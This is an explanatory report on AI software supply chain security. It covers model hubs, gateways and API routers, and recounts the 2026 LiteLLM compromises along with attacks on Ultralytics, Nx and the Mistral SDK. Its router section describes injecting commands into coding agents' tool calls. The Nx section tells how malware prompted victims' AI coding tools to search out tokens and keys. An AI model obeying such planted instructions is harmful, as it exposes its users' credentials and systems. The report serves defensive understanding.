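# Security of AI Software Supply Chains: Model Weights, Third-Party SDKs and Multi-Provider Routing

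## What an AI application depends on and whom it trusts

The supply chain of an AI application is everything in it that other people wrote, trained or operate: software packages, model files, and the servers that carry requests to a model and return its answers. Attackers have long exploited the supply chain of ordinary software by slipping malicious code into popular packages. Language models add new kinds of dependencies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), prompt templates and training datasets alongside the usual packages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds tokenizers, plug-ins and the manifests that describe an agent's tools. The practical problem is to work out what someone who controls each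 part of the chain could do, and whether the user would notice.

A coding agent is a program that gives a language model access to a code repository and a command line. The agent works in a loop. It sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with text and often with a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as a shell command. The agent carries out the call and sends back the result. A coding agent's tools run on the developer's own machine, so whatever the agent executes runs with the developer's permissions (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*).

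The company buys access to models from three providers. Its agent sends every request to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, which is a program that puts several providers behind one interface. LiteLLM runs on the company's own server and contacts two of the providers directly. The third does not sell in the company's country, so LiteLLM reaches it through an API router, a forwarding service run by an outside firm. For code that must stay in the building, the company also runs an open-weight model, which a developer downloaded from Hugging Face, a public model hub.

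### Packages, registries and release pipelines

A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number, which a developer installs with one command. Python packages mostly come from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm. Most packages need other packages, called transitive dependencies, which the installer also fetches. An agent framework can bring in dozens of them, most written by people the developer has never heard of. LiteLLM and the SDKs an application uses to call model providers are installed this way.

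Installed code runs with the rights of the program that loads it, so it can usually read that program's files, memory and keys. Sometimes it runs even if no program loads it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker's code in the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 ran every time Python started, whether or not the application used LiteLLM.

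A package's author publishes to the registry through a release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes the software and holds the credentials to do so. Whoever controls the pipeline can publish under the author's name without touching the author's source code. A single credential may be enough to gain that control. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that one key, which the company had accidentally exposed and never revoked, led the October attacker to a token with control over all of LiteLLM's repositories.

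*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mention components for language models. Of these, 162 concern PyPI packages and 96 concern npm packages. In a random sample of 100 advisories, labelled by hand using a standard list of ten risks, 44% fell under "supply chain". This category covers any risk from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, and an advisory documents a flaw that attackers may never have exploited. The study found no new kind of coding error specific to AI software; the flaws were mostly familiar ones, such as programs executing text from untrusted sources.

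### What a model repository contains

A model on a hub is a folder of files, made up mostly of weights, the learned numbers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of format. Weights-only formats can't be used until the user separately supplies a definition of the model, while self-contained formats restore the whole model in one call. Some formats store code objects directly. The best known, Python's pickle, can run code during loading.

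A model's weights come with a configuration file, usually config.json. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that software needs this file to rebuild the model's architecture before it can load the weights. The tokenizer files define how to cut text into the numbered units that the model processes. The chat template is a short script that turns a list of messages into the single string a chat model expects. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* warns that a template that differs from the one used in training usually causes a severe and silent loss of quality. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that users can edit the template file directly. This is convenient, but it also lets anyone who can alter that one file add words to every conversation without changing the weights.

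Some repositories also contain Python code, because a configuration file cannot express every new architecture. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. On ModelScope, another hub, the share was 4.65%. This code runs when the user loads the model with the trust_remote_code setting on, and it has the same privileges as any other program the user starts. A count of repositories understates the exposure because some popular ones contain custom code, including DeepSeek-R1, which the paper uses to explain the mechanism.

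When the company in the example downloads a model, it trusts both the uploader and the hub. An uploader might publish a doctored copy of a well-known model, or an attacker might hijack a reputable uploader's account. Siddiq and colleagues describe a circle of assumptions in which users treat reputation and download counts as signs of safety, the hub's maintainers expect uploaders to publish carefully, and uploaders expect the hub to check the models.

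Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, examines pickle files for suspicious modules and also runs scanners from two outside firms. But attackers can also target the hub itself. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials in July. It found no evidence of tampering with public models.

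### Keys and plaintext

An API key is a secret string that a provider issues to a customer. Anyone who has it can use the provider's models at that customer's expense. In the example, the developers never hold the providers' keys. The gateway issues each developer a separate key and attaches the provider's key when it forwards a request, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all the keys it holds. The API router works similarly. Its operator owns the account with the third provider, and the company holds only a key that the router issued.

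Requests and responses can also contain secrets. An agent that opens a configuration file sends its contents, including any passwords, to the model. Help Net Security reports a case from LiteLLM's investigation in which the coding agent Claude Code sometimes embedded a user's GitHub token in the body of a response. A gateway that logs response bodies then keeps a copy of the token.

Encryption protects all this only between the two ends of a connection. When the company's gateway calls a provider directly, those ends are the gateway and the provider, and nobody in between can read the traffic. When it calls through the API router, the first encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, picks one of its own accounts with the provider, attaches that account's key, and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The response comes back the same way. The router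 therefore has every request and response in plaintext, even if both connections are secure. This doesn't require a break-in, because the company configured its gateway to send requests to the router.

A prompt sent to the third provider is therefore readable in four places: the developer's machine, the gateway, the API router and the provider.

The router both reads the traffic and writes the response that the customer receives, and the customer cannot compare that response with the original. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) observes that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the model and the client. A provider could, for instance, sign its answers so that the client could detect a change. The gap is serious for coding agents. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each response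 into the explanation that the developer reads and the tool call that the agent executes. A dishonest router can leave the explanation unchanged and add a command to the tool call.

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* treats this as a structural problem that detection alone cannot solve. That seems right for current routers. But Xie and colleagues have built a router in which the plaintext exists only inside a hardware enclave that the operator cannot inspect, so the exposure probably results from how routers are designed rather than from forwarding itself.

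### Three things called routers

The literature uses "router" and "gateway" loosely, and readers who miss this will misread its numbers. Fu and colleagues call LiteLLM the dominant open-source router. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses "API gateways" for third-party services.

Gateways and API routers differ in who operates them. A gateway is software that an organisation runs itself. The plaintext stays on the organisation's own server, and the danger comes from the gateway's code and from anyone who breaks into it. LiteLLM is the main example, and Fu and colleagues count more than 240 million downloads of its container image. An API router is a service that someone else runs. OpenRouter, a large one, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. At the other end of the market, resellers sell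 access to models, often below list price and without the provider's authorisation. Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, an essay on that study, quotes its list of reasons for using an API router: a fallback when one model fails, load balancing, lower cost, a single key for everything, and access in regions where providers restrict it.

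A learned router is a classifier that selects which model should answer a given request, usually to save money. It can run inside a gateway or an API router. Mistakes by the router, or attacks on it, change which model answers but not what the router's operator sees.

### Who can do what

The table lists what each party in the example could do if it turned malicious or if an attacker took it over.

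| Party | Run code on the company's machines | Read prompts and keys | Change responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package authors, including those of transitive dependencies | Yes, wherever the company installs the package | Yes, whatever the running program can reach | Yes, if the package runs in the agent or the gateway |
| Release pipelines | Yes, by publishing an altered package | As for package authors | As for package authors |
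| Package registries | Yes, by serving an altered package | As for package authors | As for package authors |
| Model hub | Yes, through repository code or a pickle file | Only if such code runs | Yes, those of the downloaded model |
| Uploader of the model | Yes, by the same means, or through tool calls that the model writes | Only if such code or tool calls run | Yes, those of the downloaded model |
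| Gateway | Yes, on developers' machines, through altered tool calls | Yes, all the traffic and the keys it holds | Yes, all that it forwards |
| API router | Yes, through altered tool calls | Yes, the traffic it forwards and any keys inside it | Yes, those that it forwards |
| Model providers | Yes, through tool calls that their models write | Yes, the prompts they receive and any keys inside them | Yes, they produce them |

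Every entry in the first column is "yes". Unlike a chatbot's provider, an agent's provider can run commands on the user's computer, because the agent executes what the provider sends back. How easily the provider can do this depends on whether a person approves each command, and Fu and colleagues say that most users of coding agents let them proceed without asking.

### Four separate questions

Defences against these parties answer different questions, and it is easy to credit a defence with an answer it does not give.

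A hash can show whether a file is the one somebody published. It is a short value calculated from the file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same value. Pinning means fixing a dependency to an exact version or, more strictly, to the hash of an exact file. A pinned hash prevents a registry or mirror from swapping the file later without detection, but it does not protect the developer if the file was already malicious when it was pinned.

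A signature is a value that the holder of a private key calculates for a file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It ties the file to the key but does not prove who made the file or from what source, because an attacker may have the key or control the machine that signs with it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that in the October attack, the pipeline produced signed packages from a lookalike repository, while the official source for that version contained no malware. A user who checked the hash and the signature, and even read the official source, could still have installed the malware.

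An AI application depends on its model files, or the service it calls, behaving as claimed. Weights with the right hash from a known uploader may still contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A router may return answers from a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Users have to test for these problems, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

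Who sees the data depends on where each encrypted connection ends and what software runs there. Remote attestation, a signed report from hardware about the software it is running, can help a customer find out. Xie and colleagues caution that attestation proves only which code is running, so somebody still has to establish that the code is harmless.

Each kind of evidence on these questions has its own weakness. Incident reports prove that an attack worked, but the victim often writes the timeline. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, notes that the two-hour window of the October attack was the maintainers' own account, that the detailed analysis came from a firm selling protection, and that nobody knew how many systems had installed the release. Scans of model hubs cover millions of repositories but mostly find untidy code. When Siddiq and colleagues ran one checker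 on Hugging Face, 78% of its findings were a single low-severity coding habit. Laboratory experiments show what an attacker could do once in place, but Fu and colleagues start from a malicious router, so their results cannot show how common such routers are. Field measurements with decoys give a better indication of that, but they miss thieves who leave the decoys alone. Statistical audits can reveal that a service's answers differ from what they should be, but a service that detects the auditor can return the expected answers during the audit. Cryptographic guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, and for Xie and colleagues' router these include sound hardware and an honest provider.

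## The two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they stole a credential for uploading packages and put two altered versions on PyPI. In October an attacker gained control of the company's GitHub repositories and used LiteLLM's release pipeline to build, sign and publish a third malicious version. LiteLLM had rebuilt that pipeline after the first attack, largely to prevent a repeat.

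LiteLLM is an attractive target because a gateway holds provider keys and often runs on a server where cloud credentials are also accessible. It is also popular, with more than 95 million downloads a month according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

### From a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, an Aqua Security program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used a Trivy service account named aqua-bot to publish a malicious release, version 0.69.4, on GitHub and in Docker registries, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step that GitHub users add to their pipelines to run Trivy. A tag is a label that can be moved from one state of the code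 to another, so a project that requested an old, trusted version of trivy-action by one of these tags received the attackers' code.

LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its security checks. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reproduces the command in LiteLLM's script, which installed the newest Trivy available. The script did not specify a version or check a hash, so any run after the poisoned release could have fetched it.

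Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* why they think the compromise of Trivy, a scanner, led to a compromised release. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two container registries, stored as plain environment variables that any program in the pipeline could read. Trivy did not need these credentials, but nothing prevented it from reading them.

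On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline, and soon did the same with version 1.82.8. ITPro reports that the security firm Endor Labs found malicious code in both versions that did not appear in the project's GitHub repository. Reading the source on GitHub before upgrading would therefore not have revealed the malicious code.

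The link to Trivy is probable but not certain. Dholakia and Jaff call it their "present understanding", and LiteLLM's first notices also said that someone might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. But both the timing and the malware suggest Trivy. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes the same credential-stealing code in both attacks.

TeamPCP seems to have chosen its targets for their access to secrets, since scanners and gateways both tend to run where valuable credentials are within reach. Endor Labs' Kiran Raj told ITPro that the group's month-long campaign had reached five software ecosystems: GitHub Actions, Docker Hub, npm, PyPI and OpenVSX, a registry of extensions for code editors. The targets included a second security tool, Checkmarx's KICS.

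### Running on import and running at every start

The two March versions carried the same kind of malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid it in proxy_server.py, a file in LiteLLM's gateway. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the code ran when a program imported that module. Installing the package without importing the module would not have triggered it.

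Version 1.82.8 kept this code and added a file called litellm_init.pth. In Python, .pth files list extra folders to search for packages, and Python reads all of them each time it starts. It also executes any line in them that begins with "import", a feature meant for small set-up tasks. A package that includes a .pth file can therefore run code in every Python program in the same environment, even those that don't use the package. This includes pip, the usual tool for removing Python packages, so using pip to uninstall LiteLLM would start the malware before removing it.

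This second method reached many more programs, but it also exposed the attack. The malware started another Python process, which read the .pth file at startup and launched the malware again, starting yet another process. This is called a fork bomb, and Snyk concludes that the attackers had not intended it. A user named McMahon noticed the problem when his computer ran out of memory and froze shortly after Python started. He traced it to the newly installed LiteLLM package, found the 34,628-byte .pth file and published his findings. Within an hour, people were discussing them on Reddit and Hacker News. Version 1.82.7 did not have this fault, so the theft might have continued for much longer if the attackers had stopped at that version.

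The malware searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company. ITPro also lists cryptocurrency wallets and the .env files where developers often keep their keys among the targets. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, the malware tried to start a container with extensive privileges on every server in the cluster. It could also install a background service that kept checking for more programs to download.

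Deleting the package was therefore not enough, so LiteLLM told its users to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen and replace it.

### How long the March versions were available

Accounts of the March attack give exposure windows from 40 minutes to more than five hours, mainly because they measure different things. According to LiteLLM's notices, PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. During the quarantine nobody could download any version of LiteLLM, as a contributor noted at the time in HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff add that PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the two versions by 16:00 UTC.

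LiteLLM nevertheless warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, a sensible precaution because a company's internal mirror or build cache can keep serving a file after PyPI has withdrawn it. LiteLLM also circulated scripts for searching old build logs from 08:00 to 12:44. That range starts more than two and a half hours before the first malicious upload, so it includes a search margin and doesn't show how long the malicious files were available. Fresh downloads from PyPI were exposed for 40 minutes.

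Those 40 minutes were dangerous mostly for people who had not pinned LiteLLM to a version, including some who had never chosen to install it. LiteLLM's notice mentions agent frameworks and other tools that install it as a transitive dependency, so a routine build of an unrelated project could fetch the malware.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle containing the program and everything it needs to run, were not affected. LiteLLM builds the image from a list of exact package versions, and the build did not rely on the compromised packages. Pinning versions this way is only part of the explanation. The attackers could probably have replaced the image itself, because the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same environment as the PyPI credentials. LiteLLM reported no sign that they had tried, but the October attacker did publish an image.

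### The rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM paused new releases for several days while it investigated. It compared the published files of its earlier releases, from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, with their source code and found no tampering. Google's Mandiant unit helped with the forensic work, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the findings on older releases. On 30 March the company released version 1.83.0 through a new pipeline.

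*Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia, 2026) lists the main changes. Tests and security scans now run in isolated environments, and the release process runs from a separate repository, so a poisoned scanner would no longer run alongside the release credentials. LiteLLM also began pinning its pipeline tools to exact files and planned a cooldown before adopting new versions of them.

The most important change for PyPI was trusted publishing. A project without it stores a long-lived PyPI token in its pipeline, and anyone who copies the token can upload packages from any computer until somebody revokes it. LiteLLM believes an attacker did this in March.

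Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored upload token. The maintainers tell PyPI once which repository and which automated workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived signed statement of its identity. The workflow sends the statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the repository and workflow with the ones on record. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that soon expires. A thief who reads the pipeline's stored secrets therefore can't use them to upload a package the next day.

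PyPI can use this exchange to determine where the upload comes from, but not whether the person who started the workflow was authorized to do so or whether the workflow still matches what the maintainers wrote. Anyone who can change and run the approved workflow can therefore publish.

LiteLLM began signing its Docker images and made release tags immutable, so that nobody could quietly replace an image under an existing version number. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to confirm that a release came from LiteLLM even if somebody had stolen its registry credentials. The company also required a person to take part in each release. IT-Administrator reports that only one account could publish releases, and that LiteLLM tied it to a particular laptop in its office.

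These measures deal with the March attack thoroughly, but nearly all of them depend on GitHub settings that the owners of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation can change.

### From a public key to a signed release

LiteLLM's account of the October attack changed during the company's investigation. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), published on 23 October, is the version to rely on. Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security. He and Wang call this version the canonical account and acknowledge that earlier updates contained mistakes.

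The events that led to the malicious release began almost five months earlier, on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product for running AI agents. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but "key revocation did not occur for the master key", according to the analysis quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The key stayed valid for 136 days before the attacker used it.

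The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given them the personal token of one of the organisation's owners, with all of the owner's rights. It could instead have created a separate account for the agents, limited to the repositories they worked on. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform, extracted the token and gained control over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

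The attacker then collected more credentials through LiteLLM's automation. Someone who can change a pipeline's instructions can make it send its stored secrets elsewhere. The attacker committed workflows that did this and obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

The laptop-bound account should still have prevented the attacker from publishing a release with these tokens. But that same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company as saying it did this "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases". The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's, so on GitHub it appeared that two engineers had followed the rule.

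Before that, the attacker had to alter the release workflow. Branch protection, a GitHub setting that stops people from changing important code without review, should have prevented this. According to IT-Administrator, which drew on LiteLLM's first account, the attacker used the owner's token to switch the protection off and overwrote the workflow. The altered workflow took its source code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. LiteLLM's pipeline then built version 1.107.0 from this source, signed it and published it on 21 October.

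The attacker also used one of the three accounts to delete the records of these workflow runs. Help Net Security notes that this limited the logs available to investigators.

In its updates of 21 October, LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had entered an internal LiteLLM gateway through a recently patched vulnerability and found the tokens in its logs. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this theory, which has since been corrected, though LiteLLM left its original updates online as a record. The first theory would have made log files and patching the main concern, but the later analysis points to a key that LiteLLM knew about and forgot to revoke.

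### Why the new safeguards did not stop it

The table shows the part each safeguard played in the two attacks. The second column describes how the March attack would have gone if the safeguard had already existed.

| Safeguard | Against the March attack | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated build environments | A poisoned scanner could not have read the release credentials | The attacker entered with an owner's token and needed no scanner |
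| Trusted publishing | The attackers would have found no PyPI token to steal | The upload came from the approved workflow, so PyPI accepted it |
| Signed Docker images | Not tested, since the attackers published no image | LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Immutable release tags | Not tested, for the same reason | Old versions stayed intact, but the attacker published a new one |
| Approval from an office laptop | Would have blocked a release through the pipeline by someone with only a stolen token | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule a few days earlier |

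Most of the safeguards worked as designed in October. Trusted publishing tied the upload to LiteLLM's workflow, and the signature came from LiteLLM's pipeline. But the attacker had gained an organisation owner's control over what the workflow contained and who could run it.

The relaxed approval rule is the exception because it is the only safeguard that LiteLLM itself had weakened. It is unclear how much the original rule would have helped. An attacker without the laptop would have needed another way past it. But an owner's token that could switch off branch protection might also have been enough to change the approval settings, so the original rule may only have delayed the attacker.

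Immutable tags protected users who had pinned their Docker image to an earlier version number. Users of "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious image, because those tags move to each new release. In March, users of the official image had been safe whichever tag they followed.

On 30 October, LiteLLM published a post titled *What we are changing after October 21*, which set out to explain why its earlier hardening had failed. The measures it had announced by late November vary in how well they address the cause. The company began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services, which addresses the cause directly. It also replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. By 15 November it had stopped storing a signing key and moved to "keyless" signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity each time it signs, much as in trusted publishing. This protects against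 a stolen signing key, but the October attacker didn't need to steal the key because the pipeline used it on the attacker's behalf.

Other changes concern different risks. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) announced in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that the company would distribute fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities privately before publishing them, because they worry that attackers with AI agents can turn a public fix into a working attack before users have upgraded. LiteLLM has promised to keep publishing every fix, but users of the public version will have to wait longer for these. The private registry opened on 12 November. On 23 November, LiteLLM posted that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped to harden the product and that fixes were on the way.

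### What the October version took

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to LiteLLM. The cloud security firm Wiz says it was quarantined at 13:20. The Docker tags pointed to the malicious image for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20.

The attacker used Python's start-up files again, this time without the fork bomb. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, lists three added files: cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py. cook.pth works like the .pth file in the March attack. Python also looks for a file named sitecustomize.py whenever it starts and runs it, a feature meant to let administrators apply local settings. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Microsoft, also traces the credential theft to Python's start-up mechanism.

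The script cook.py collected credentials and sent them to another lookalike domain. On Linux and macOS, sitecustomize.py served as a backdoor that regularly checked a file on GitHub for the name of a server from which to download and run more code. Researchers saw only test values in that file before GitHub removed it. The attacker may never have used the backdoor, but anyone still running the malware was exposed to it until the file was removed.

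The October malware targeted AI credentials more than its predecessor did. Besides cloud credentials, SSH keys and browser logins, it looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also queried the table where a LiteLLM gateway stores its customers' provider keys. Tech Trenches quotes LiteLLM's view that the attacker was after "upstream inference API tokens", meaning the providers' API keys. Researchers at the supply-chain security firm Socket cautioned that the code shows what the attacker wanted but does not prove that the theft succeeded on any particular gateway.

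Ankura notes that the October incident has no known link to TeamPCP. The two attacks used a similar start-up trick, but that is weak evidence of a connection because the March attack had made the technique public.

### Exposure and proven harm

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0, using a public database of PyPI's download records. This figure is not a reliable count of victims, because it includes automated builds, mirrors, security researchers and possibly hundreds of downloads by a single company, while leaving out everyone who pulled the Docker image. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the attack had probably hit tens of thousands of users, which a download count cannot establish.

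The count suggests that pinning protected a large majority of installations. Socket puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the 101 minutes before the quarantine, as timed by Wiz. If traffic that day was normal, only about a fifth of downloads fetched the malicious version, even though it was the newest. Most of the rest probably came from projects that had pinned an older version. This calculation is rough because traffic varies over the day.

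Wiz also found the clearest evidence of harm in October. About four and a half hours after the malware had sent off its data, the attacker began testing Amazon cloud credentials stolen from build machines and Kubernetes servers. The attacker checked whether they gave access to the AI models on Amazon Bedrock, a practice that Wiz associates with "LLMjacking", or running models at a victim's expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the victim's users, roles and access keys. This activity proves that somebody used the stolen credentials, which can't be established from download counts or analysis of the malware. Because the testing began within hours, a company that replaced its keys the next morning was probably too late.

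The best-known figures for the March compromise come from an archive of stolen data. In August, Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks stolen credentials, analysed 153 gigabytes from the archive and linked them to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security firm, reported close to 2,500 exposed organisations. The two counts are nearly identical, so they may rest on the same data.

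Neither count measures how many companies were breached. A company's domain can appear in such an archive because an employee's work address was on an infected laptop, or because a supplier held a password for one of its systems. The credential may have been out of date or too limited to be useful, or it may have given access to the company's main database. Establishing that any one of the 2,488 organisations was breached would require evidence that somebody used a credential from the archive to get in, such as an entry in the company's access logs or the company's own admission.

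The archive is still stronger evidence than the October download count, because it shows that data connected with these organisations reached the thieves. A download shows only that a computer fetched the file. The number of organisations that suffered intrusions after March could be far below 2,500, and these counts can't be used to estimate it.

### What a victim's own account can establish

Only LiteLLM could have revealed that its team had marked the master key for revocation but left it active, and that it had loosened the approval rule a few days before the attack. These admissions are more credible because they are embarrassing, and a company trying to look good would be unlikely to invent them.

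Outsiders could check other parts of LiteLLM's account independently. Several security firms analyzed the malicious packages and agree on how they worked. PyPI's records confirm roughly when the files were available. Socket found the lookalike repository's name in the Docker image's build records.

The company's interpretations deserve more caution, especially the early ones. On 21 October LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls to be successful". According to its own analysis two days later, one forgotten key led to the owner's token, which led to two more, and together the three tokens were enough to defeat branch protection and the approval rule. The controls were therefore not independent, because someone who held the first key could get past all of them. The early statement may still have been honest, since the investigators did not yet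 know how the attacker had obtained the tokens and the three thefts could have looked unrelated.

Claims that the attacker did nothing else are the hardest to support, because the attacker had held owner's rights over every repository since 10 October, eleven days before the malicious release, and had deleted some of the records. LiteLLM declared on the first day that all previous versions were safe, and Wiz's researchers named 1.106.2 as the latest safe version. The most convincing check would be to compare each published file with its source code, as LiteLLM did in March. That comparison would also have exposed version 1.107.0, since the official source did not contain the malware.

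A compromised vendor also sees little of what happens to its users. LiteLLM could explain how the malware got into its package, but it could not see the machines that installed it. Wiz, which could observe some of the affected cloud accounts, provided the evidence that stolen credentials were being used. The reports would omit any customer that never checked its own logs.

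## Other compromised SDKs, build tools and agent add-ons

Since at least 2022, attackers have tampered with packages besides LiteLLM that AI developers install, and since 2025 they have also targeted the add-ons that agents load.

### Torchtriton and Ultralytics

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, kept a package called torchtriton on its own server for people who installed its nightly test builds. In December 2022 an attacker registered the same name on PyPI, where nobody had claimed it. The installer searched both places and picked the PyPI copy. This kind of attack, known as dependency confusion, requires no stolen credentials. According to PyTorch's notice, anyone who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the attacker's package. When imported, the package sent out system details, SSH keys and other files from the user's home folder.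 PyTorch renamed its own package and registered a placeholder on PyPI.

Two years later, an attacker exploited the build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. The project's GitHub automation handled pull requests (proposed code changes) from strangers and inserted each request's branch name into a command. The attacker put a command in a branch name and used it to poison the build cache, a store of files that the release pipeline reused. The pipeline then published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner, although the public source code was clean.

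Trusted publishing did not protect Ultralytics because the attacker's first uploads came from the approved workflow. Days later the attacker uploaded two more versions directly, using an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. The October attack on LiteLLM exploited the same two weaknesses, a pipeline that signed any package it received and a forgotten credential.

### Nx and the victim's own AI tools

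Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects. In August 2025 attackers obtained its npm publishing token through a GitHub workflow that executed text from pull request titles, and published eight malicious versions. The versions were available for five hours and 20 minutes before users' warnings led to their removal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, which relays an analysis by the security firm StepSecurity.

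The malware looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted them to search for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, .env files and cryptocurrency wallets. StepSecurity called it the first known malware to use developers' AI tools in this way. The attackers did not need to write the search code themselves, and a coding agent that reads many files is unlikely to look suspicious on a developer's machine.

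The malware then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the results there. It needed no server of its own, but anyone who knew the naming pattern could find the stolen secrets. Within two days, attackers were using stolen GitHub tokens to make companies' private repositories public. Thousands of these repositories were exposed, even though the packages had been removed from npm.

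### The Mistral SDK

Shortly after midnight UTC on 12 May 2026, someone uploaded version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python SDK of the French model provider Mistral, to PyPI. Mistral had never made this version. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the project's repository contained no tag, commit or workflow run for it. The upload bypassed the normal release pipeline, which used trusted publishing.

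The attacker must therefore have had another credential that PyPI accepted, perhaps an old token like the one used against Ultralytics. Mistral (2026) found that an affected developer's device was involved and that the attack had not reached the company's infrastructure.

The malicious code ran when a program on Linux imported the SDK. Averlon's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* explains that installing the package alone did not start the malware. Once started, the malware downloaded a second program, named after Hugging Face's transformers library, and left it running in the background to collect credentials. According to LiteLLM, researchers also found a branch of the code that, on machines in certain regions, had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.

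PyPI offered the version for about three hours. OSV, an open database of known threats, published its entry for the package, *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), at 05:49 UTC, more than an hour and a half after PyPI stopped offering the package. A scanner that relied on this entry could have found the malware on a machine afterwards but could not have blocked its installation.

The same attackers published nine malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages. These did nothing because their start-up script pointed to a file that did not exist.

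The upload belonged to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which OSV and LiteLLM attribute to TeamPCP, the group behind LiteLLM's March compromise. It reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. The second PyPI package was guardrails-ai, a framework for checking model output, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026).

Mistral traces its compromise to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to GitLab, TanStack's attackers combined three weaknesses: a workflow that gave outsiders' pull requests too many rights, a build cache they could poison, and an identity token they could read from the build machine's memory. InfoQ (2026) reports that they never stole an npm token, because the workflow already had permission to publish.

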